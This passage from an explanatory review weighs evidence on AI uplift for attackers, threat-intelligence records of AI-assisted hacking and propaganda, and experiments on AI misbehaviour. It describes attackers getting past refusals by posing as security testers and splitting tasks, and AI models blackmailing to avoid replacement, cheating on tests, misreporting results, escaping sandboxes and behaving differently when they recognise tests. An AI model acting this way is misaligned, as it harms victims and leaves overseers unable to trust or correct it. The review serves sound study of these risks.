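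Hacking is more like the computer tasks than the laboratory work. An agent that writes an exploit can often run it too, which leaves the novice with less to do. The small effect in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that AI would give novices little help with cyberattacks.

### Tacit knowledge and other bottlenecks

Sceptics instead attribute the laboratory result mainly to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and often an organisation, which a chatbot does not supply. Much of the relevant information was public before chatbots existed, so AI may only help people find it faster.

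The Active Site trial fits this argument fairly well. The internet group did about as well as the AI group on the main measure. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, so even a high success rate would not have shown that novices could obtain these themselves. Hong and colleagues say their results do not show whether participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

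Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers also took part in the computer-task study. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a full procedure in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not require it.

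Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group in the trial managed it. This gives some reason to doubt both that inexperience is a reliable defence and that AI is what removes the barrier, because those people learned the skill without AI.

AI might still help by coaching, since a model, unlike a search engine, can answer follow-up questions and suggest why an attempt failed. Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The Active Site trial only weakly supports this. People who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells, and the AI group thought it less useful in the eighth week than in the second. Newer models may coach better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how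 AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, which a good coach would need to do. Like other benchmarks, though, it tests the model on its own, without a beginner using it.

### Trials with newer models

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, developers had released better models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomised controlled trial) recommends running new trials every six months, and identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of skilled staff rather than money. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described a larger uplift as something future studies might find.

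Written exercises are quicker to run. For the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write instructions for a difficult but published virology procedure. Six had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 of these errors and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group's instructions were also significantly better than the internet group's. Nobody produced a complete set of instructions, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable.

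A separate group using an older model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. With about ten people in each group, differences in conditions or participants can affect the results as much as the choice of model.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 that bears on whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. Five teams, each combining biological training with skill in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants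 thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show how much the AI added, and all the participants had far more biological training than a novice.

Training matters because a person with some expertise may need much less help to become dangerous. GovAI recommends starting to pilot trials of how much AI helps experts, which will be harder to design and run. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in real life. A paid volunteer may give up sooner than a determined attacker, but also has a stocked laboratory and no need to hide.

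Even a small uplift could matter if enough people attempt an attack. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, the middle of Active Site's estimate for a typical task, 10 successful attacks would become 14, and a trial with 150 people would probably not detect the change. But if almost nobody tries, the same increase adds very little harm. Trials with volunteers cannot measure how many people want to carry out an attack, or how many of them would use AI to help.

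## Records of misuse by criminals and states

Evidence about people who attempt attacks comes from threat intelligence, which companies and governments gather from accounts, logs and victims. Hardly anyone sees a whole attack, so the same crime can look quite different depending on who investigates it.

### Who sees what

AI developers look for misuse on their own services. Automated filters flag suspicious requests, and investigators then read the conversations, work out which accounts belong together and compare details such as internet addresses with those from known attacks. If they conclude that someone is breaking the rules, they close the accounts and often warn the victims or the authorities. Security companies start from the malicious software, emails and break-ins that their customers encounter, and police start from complaints and suspects.

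| Investigator | Sees | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The attacker's requests and the model's answers | Work done with other companies' models or with open-weight models; often, whether the attack succeeded |
| Security company | Malicious software, deceptive messages and damage to customers' systems | Often, whether a person or a model wrote them; victims who are not customers |
| Police | Reported crimes, seized devices and stolen money | Crimes that nobody reports; suspects in countries that will not cooperate |

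Google can observe misuse through its Gemini models and through Mandiant, a company it owns that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both. Police publish less about AI, and mostly as warnings. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing security, since at least August. Their targets included banks, hospitals and energy companies. Such a warning helps defenders recognise an attack but does not show how many attacks have taken place.

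### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The 13,873 actions they recorded covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue, so criminals had tried to use Claude at every stage of an attack.

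About 84% of the account holders wanted Claude's help with avoiding detection, and 69% wanted help building tools, usually malicious software. Only 54 of them (6.5%) used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers the person's intent, skill and efforts to hide, and any links to known attackers. Claude itself grades the skill, based on the person's requests and use of tools.
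- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how much the model could contribute to the harm, and how the person was using it. Tools that let a model act by itself score highest.
- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences.

The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts whose users moved through networks averaged 56.4, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

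Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of that rise. They also selected accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, so the 832 are not a random sample of the accounts Anthropic banned. The impact score includes potential consequences, so an attack can score highly without hurting anyone. The score also does not measure uplift, because it involves no comparison with other tools.

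Skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues conclude that a person no longer needs much skill to be dangerous. Another possible explanation is that Claude cannot judge skill very accurately from someone's requests.

### One criminal's logs

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published in July 2026, examines a single Russian-speaking criminal much more closely. The security company obtained 200 logs of the criminal's sessions with Google's Gemini coding agent, covering about a month. The criminal typed requests in ordinary Russian, such as asking which infected computers were online, and the agent wrote the code, ran the commands and fixed most of the faults. The operation was small, controlling eight computers in a dental clinic.

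The six minutes in the title are how long the agent took to set up a new server for controlling those computers. But the computers did not reconnect at first. By Trend Micro's own timeline, the criminal regained control of them all two hours and 40 minutes after the first instruction, having taken a break and then shut down the old server on the agent's advice.

Trend Micro also states that the criminal did just 11% of the work, a figure that actually measures the criminal's share of the text in the logs. Coding agents produce a lot of text, and a five-word instruction that picks a victim can matter more than a page of code. Trend Micro's other estimates, that the agent did all the coding and 90% of the fault-finding, come closer to measuring work, but the company does not explain how it calculated them.

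The refusals may be more informative than the percentages, because they give rare direct evidence of what an attacker does when AI will not help. The agent refused, for instance, to build a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible. According to the logs, the criminal switched to another task when they could not get around a refusal, which suggests that they could not have done the refused tasks alone. AI also failed the criminal in other ways. For example, an attempt to enter a company's network with stolen passwords failed because the session had grown too long for the model to keep track of.

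### The 80% ransomware claim

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) made a much broader claim in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from April. Two of its four authors worked with the cybersecurity group at MIT's business school, Sloan, and two for the company Safe Security. They examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 80.83% of them to attackers who used AI. By September, Sivesind (2025) had written in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" all those attacks and that criminals were using agents to run whole campaigns.

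The method could not support this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, the method appears to have treated any gang known to have used AI for anything as having used it to create malicious software. Suppose one gang carries out 80 of every 100 attacks, and one of its members once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note. The AI-enabled share would then be 80%, even though AI contributed to only one attack. The leading gangs already had capable programmers and little need for a chatbot's code.

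Techzine reports further complaints that the paper included malicious software that had been inactive for years, and that it was unclear how the authors had established that AI was involved. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* reproduces comments by Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who investigates break-ins for a living. Beaumont said such investigations find the usual ways in, such as stolen passwords and equipment without the latest security fixes. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the criticism, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

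The withdrawal leaves the 80% figure unsupported, but it does not establish that the true share was close to zero. Beaumont's records show how attackers got in, but are less likely to show whether a model helped to sort the stolen passwords or write the message that tricked an employee.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The other disputed claim has held up better. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

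The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included finding weaknesses, breaking in, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data. The company based this estimate on the volume and speed of requests, which at times reached several per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as when to attack and what to take. In one example, one to four hours of work by Claude needed only two to ten minutes of human attention.

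Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have found passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude.

Critics focused on the report's omissions. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* points out that the report did not name the victims or explain how Anthropic had detected the campaign and linked it to China. The report also contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies can look for in their own records. Without them, outsiders had almost no way to check Anthropic's account.

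They also doubted its importance. Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here", since they had relied on common hacking tools. Other researchers said agents could not yet carry out long tasks without human help. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why a model would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when it frustrated everybody else. Tim Mitchell of Sophos thought there was nothing new to defend against, but that defenders would have much less time to notice an attack.

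### Which objections survived

Later cases are the strongest evidence against the argument that agents could not do this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several unconnected groups working in a similar way. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14 of them. In about 34 hours, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work like temporary passes, from over 40 companies' accounts, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

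These cases come from the same company that critics did not trust, so they cannot settle the matter on their own. But Trend Micro's logs concern a different company's model, and Google's reports describe a similar change. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was still writing mainly about attackers becoming more productive. In May, the group identified the first criminal use of a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI's help, according to the Google analyst Larsen in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*. In September, the group described a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider.

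*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers Google's November report on a system of AI agents that compares a program's code before and after its maker publishes a fix. The system works out what the flaw was, writes an exploit and launches it, all without a person. Google found it on a server that its operators had left exposed, along with data stolen from victims. This is good evidence that the system was in use, but "fully automated" needs some qualification, because people built the system and presumably hoped to gain something from the stolen data. According to Markovic, it was also labelled a pilot in a note in one of its files. Google described the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, which are weaker evidence than a name or a payment.

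The fairly ordinary answer to Tentler's question is that the attackers lied. The espionage group lied about who it was, and the criminal Trend Micro described used a text file that identified the user to Gemini as an authorised security tester. Cutting off access has also proved a less reliable way for developers to stop such attacks than Infosecurity Magazine had argued. The activist worked for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and the system that Google found could also use models running on its operators' own machines.

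Beaumont's point about novelty has held up. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, and Google also found familiar methods. But Anthropic also says that attacks now require less labour. If one person can do the work of a team, defenders may face many more attacks of a kind they already understand.

Invented results also remain a problem. After the developers of the PHP programming language fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them.

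Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about missing evidence. Its September report lists technical indicators for several cases, and Microsoft had already publicly described a method that one of the groups used to attack hotel guests. Even so, The National (2026) quotes a social media user's complaint that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". This is still true of much of the report, since only Anthropic holds the conversations. None of the later evidence confirms the details of the 2025 campaign.

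How much an agent does alone is also a poor guide to the damage it causes. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and that people generally kept control over choosing targets and making money from the results.

### Propaganda with and without an audience

OpenAI's recent reports are mainly about covert influence operations, in which people hide who is behind a political message. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China. One posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described an elaborate campaign to promote a supposed research institute. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences.

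The operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, had a wider reach. A Russian group ran a false research centre in Latin America, and an Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under invented names. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-category scale of reach, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. Yet Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that, in most cases, OpenAI did not see the Russian group use its models to write campaign material. The group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. It may have produced the propaganda by hand or with another company's model, and OpenAI would not be able to tell which. The operators themselves also reported some of the claimed successes, and they may have wanted to impress whoever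 was paying them.

Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 false news sites. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. Among Anthropic's cases, state broadcasters had the widest genuine reach, and they already had an audience. Many propagandists seem to find it harder to attract readers than to produce text.

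### Faster but sloppier

Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, told a conference in November 2026 that the idea that AI automatically makes people better hackers is "marketing nonsense" that the data do not support (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*).

Larson's examples come from real campaigns. Proofpoint often finds malware that does not work, or whose comments describe one thing while the code does another. One fraud group used to impersonate US government bodies convincingly, but since it adopted AI, its emails often do not match their subject lines or attachments, and some are blank. Its fake websites have also begun to look alike, which makes them easier to recognise. In August, attackers used AI to write an exploit for a series of browser flaws, but it often malfunctioned and was so noisy that defenders could easily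 spot it. Google similarly observed that attackers' AI agents currently trade stealth for speed.

The fraud group is especially useful evidence because Proofpoint could compare the same people's work before and after they adopted AI. But a security company will notice AI most easily when it leaves mistakes. A good email written by a model looks like any other good email, so nobody counts it as an AI-assisted attack. Proofpoint's examples therefore show that AI can make attackers' work worse, but not how often it does.

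Larson also accepts that AI makes campaigns faster and easier to expand. A drop in quality therefore need not reduce the harm. Suppose a group of gangs makes 500 attempts a year and succeeds in 10% of them, or 50. If AI triples the attempts but carelessness halves the success rate, they succeed in 75 of 1,500. Losses could therefore rise by half even if Larson is right about sophistication.

### A $6.3 billion theft

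In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A November Futurism article reports that Binance's own investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the hack and that every other step could have been done without AI. On this account, Binance's AI system mattered more to the hack than the attackers' did.

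A statistician could reasonably record the theft as an AI-enabled attack, an attack on an AI system or an ordinary theft. The amount stolen is nearly eight times the recorded worldwide total of ransom payments for 2024, so the classification of this one theft could determine whether AI crime appears to have risen sharply.

Even an agreed label would not show how much of the loss AI caused, because that depends on what would have happened without it. The hackers might have found another way in and taken the same amount, taken less, needed another six months or given up. AI would be responsible for a different share of the $6.3 billion in each case. Segal's argument makes it more plausible that they would have taken the same amount, since they had clearly put a lot of effort into methods that did not need AI, but it does not rule out the other outcomes.

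Most threat intelligence cannot show what an attacker would have done without AI, because investigators see only the attack that happened. In its September report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for differences in speed, scale and depth. Nobody can randomly deny AI to half of a group of criminals, as researchers can with volunteers in a trial. The nearest equivalent is to watch how attackers respond to a ban or a refusal. Attackers who stop when they lose access to a model probably depended on it, while those who carry on as before did not. However, a developer that closes an account usually cannot see what the account's owner does next.

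### The ones who get caught

Detected misuse is also an unrepresentative sample of all misuse. Google found the automated attack system because its operators had left a server exposed. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates exposed the address of a server and several passwords. More careful attackers leave fewer traces, and they can avoid developers' monitoring by using open-weight models.

Suppose 1,000 careless criminals and 100 skilled ones use a developer's model, and the developer bans 500 of the careless ones but only 5 of the skilled ones. Skilled criminals make up 9% of the criminals using the model but only 1% of those banned, so the developer's records make misuse look more amateurish than it is. If the developer improves its methods and bans 20 of the skilled ones, its records will show four times as many skilled criminals as before, even though the number using the model has not changed.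 Better detection could explain part of the rise in risk scores that Guru and colleagues found.

Publication distorts the picture in the other direction, because companies choose which cases to describe and have commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to choose dramatic ones. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it has found. Such reports therefore describe the most impressive of the attackers who were careless enough to be noticed. Readers cannot infer from them what the average criminal does with AI or what the most capable criminals can do.

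Counts that do not require detecting AI use avoid some of these problems. Google recorded 22 zero-days that attackers had exploited in August 2026, compared with about 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase came as AI models were becoming much better at finding and exploiting flaws. But the count includes attacks by people who used no AI, and it depends on how hard defenders were looking.

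## Experiments on harmful behaviour that nobody asked for

Threat intelligence concerns people who want to do harm, so to study unintended outcomes, researchers have to test what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. These behavioural experiments measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice, whereas hacking benchmarks measure capability, meaning what it can do when told to. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that a model can have one without the other. It might try to stop a researcher from shutting it down but not know which commands would work, or it might know the commands and never use them unprompted.

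In most of these experiments, researchers give an agent a goal, put an obstacle in its way and leave a harmful shortcut open. For example, an agent might have to finish a sales report by five o'clock, but the last figures it needs are in a folder it has been told not to open. The password is in an email it has read. Because a model's output varies from run to run, researchers repeat the scenario many times and count how often the agent opens the folder.

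If an agent misbehaves in 30 of 100 runs under a deadline, running the scenario again without the deadline would show whether time pressure made a difference. The agent should also have an honest option, such as telling its user that the figures are missing, because a test in which it can only fail or misbehave reveals little about what it would do in ordinary use.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, then tests whether it converts 0 to 32 and 100 to 212. The agent could write a program that contains only those two answers, which would pass both tests but fail at any other temperature.

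Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well, which reinforces any behaviour that earns the reward, including cheating that the scoring fails to catch. Anthropic's researchers have reported that learning to cheat in training can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's training, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce those experiments with open models and tools.

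Cheating is common in current models. In July 2026, AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Models seem especially likely to cheat when a task is impossible. In the OpenAI experiment that led to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

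### The blackmail experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. Anthropic gave a model control of an email account at a fictional company and the goal of promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Developers have since replaced all these models. Other scenarios gave the models a chance to leak documents to a competitor or, in an extreme case, to let an executive die.

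Anthropic also ran a version in which the models faced neither a conflict over their goal nor a threat of replacement. None of them blackmailed anyone, so the pressures in the story, rather than knowledge of the affair alone, led to the blackmail. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages of the study in which Anthropic says it knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

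### Lessons from a chimpanzee

*Lessons from a Chimp*, published a month later, criticised research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. Its 12 authors worked at AISI, which itself tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They compared the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

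Summerfield and colleagues saw four similar weaknesses in the work on AI.

In one anecdote from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit by posing as a blind person who needed help with an online puzzle. People who retell the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that some of these studies lack clear hypotheses and controls. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. A model that simply follows instructions would do the same. A study of chess counted unexpected moves as hacking, though these might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues did accept the chess result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of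 games.

**Weak theory and contrived scenarios.** Many experiments gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, and nobody would be alarmed. Anthropic itself acknowledged that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

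Summerfield and colleagues objected to researchers describing models in mentalistic language, such as writing that they "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming". They compared a model to an actor, who can play a convincing gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. Anthropic's post on blackmail used this kind of language when it attributed the harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning".

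They did not conclude that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models. They wanted stronger evidence because they took the danger seriously.

### How far the criticisms hold

Researchers who study worst cases can argue that one example proves that something is possible. Summerfield and colleagues accepted that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but argued that only repetition can distinguish a tendency from chance. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or mistaken. The two positions are compatible, since a single run can establish what Goldstein and Sastry called plausibility without showing how common the behaviour is.

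The complaint about contrivance fits the blackmail experiment much better than the complaint about missing controls, which is weak here because Anthropic counted the results and ran a version without the pressures. Those controls showed which parts of the scenario mattered, but not how often the model's imminent replacement, a secret affair and the lack of any other way out would occur together in a real office.

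Another reply is that people should act even on weak evidence because a catastrophe would be so bad. Summerfield and colleagues answered that the stakes should not change how anyone reads the evidence. That is right, but a developer can still restrict an agent's access because a danger is possible, while admitting that nobody knows how likely it is.

Claude models have since broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, which suggests that artificial tests can detect tendencies that matter elsewhere. However, Anthropic drew the connection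 afterwards, and the break-ins also happened during tests, so they are not evidence about ordinary work.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the most useful later work for judging the criticisms. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments and wrote down the design, sample size, main outcome and predictions before each one.

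The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. Their instructions forbade them to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. If a task was impossible, they could write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

In some experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. The following results are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

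| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained a cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| Record contained an accepted cheat, but an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Record contained a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The result shows that a model that rarely cheats alone can cheat nearly every time after one change to what it reads. The 94% does not describe agents that started honest and then changed, because the comparison is between different groups of agents.

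The control conditions also showed that a sentence in the team instructions, rather than teamwork itself, made agents more likely to cheat. The sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In teams with an empty record, whose instructions included it, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. When Vaid removed the sentence from the instructions of agents in teams, only 4 of 68 cheated. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 did.

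Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in a smaller experiment with one cheater on the record, where 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

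It is less clear whether the habit carries over to new tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

### Which criticisms the newer work meets

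Vaid's experiments largely answer the criticisms about anecdotes and controls, because they compare large groups and often change only a single line of text. They also answer part of the complaint about contrived scenarios, because programmers do sometimes write faulty tests and the agents could report the fault instead of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted.

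That result also limits how widely the findings apply. Vaid tested six commercial models, but GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for about 80% of the 20,111 "agents", a total that counts each agent again in every round. The agents also worked on variations of only about 20 problems. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence about one model on one kind of task, but weaker evidence about AI systems in general. In another study Vaid mentions, a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

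Vaid stored the preregistered plans in the project's own repository and intends to release them with the published article. Outsiders cannot yet compare the plans with the results, which weakens the preregistration.

Summerfield and colleagues' point about conflicting instructions still partly applies. The agents had a rule against cheating and, often, a record or a sentence implying that the system would accept a cheat. An agent might have treated that acceptance as permission. Vaid favours this explanation and relates it to research on how people follow group norms. A simpler possibility is that the record supplied working code to copy, which would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. But copying alone cannot explain the large difference that the labels made. Vaid also showed the restraint that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for by putting more weight on the labels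 than on the agents' written reasoning, which can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often one arises naturally. A Google DeepMind case study from September 2026 shows that cheating can start and spread among agents without a researcher planting it, though a single case can't establish how often this happens. According to tbreak, 100 agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one agent found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. Fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through a shared library within 27 minutes. Other agents inspected the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, all without human prompting.

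### A large fall in one test

Another kind of test measures whether an agent stays within its permitted environment. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from real systems, and counted how often they used files or credentials, such as passwords, from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

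The 3.1% is a share of scenarios that Anthropic designed to encourage harmful behaviour, not of ordinary tasks. Suppose a company's agents do two million tasks a year, and one task in 1,000 presents similar conditions. A model that behaved harmfully in 3.1% of those tasks would do so 62 times a year, and one that did so in 39% would do so 780 times. To estimate its own risk, the company would need to know how often such conditions arise, which the test cannot measure.

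Monitoring of actual use gives much lower rates. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the kinds of misbehaviour it was tracking in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in every case the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal. A good result on one behaviour may not carry over to others. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it had the information to recognise as false.

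Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that the company still bases its decisions about risk thresholds on "vibes". On this view, Anthropic collects a lot of data but hasn't said clearly which result would change its mind.

### When a model recognises a test

Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 1% of the scenarios it treats as tests and 20% of those it treats as real. If it recognises half of all tests, researchers will measure a rate of 10.5%. If a newer version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate will fall to 2.9%. The model would seem much improved, even though its rate in real use was still 20%.

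In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic did not randomly assign those beliefs, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

Newer models often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. Considering this need not affect what a model does, so Anthropic also examined internal signals for cases where it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation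 as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%.

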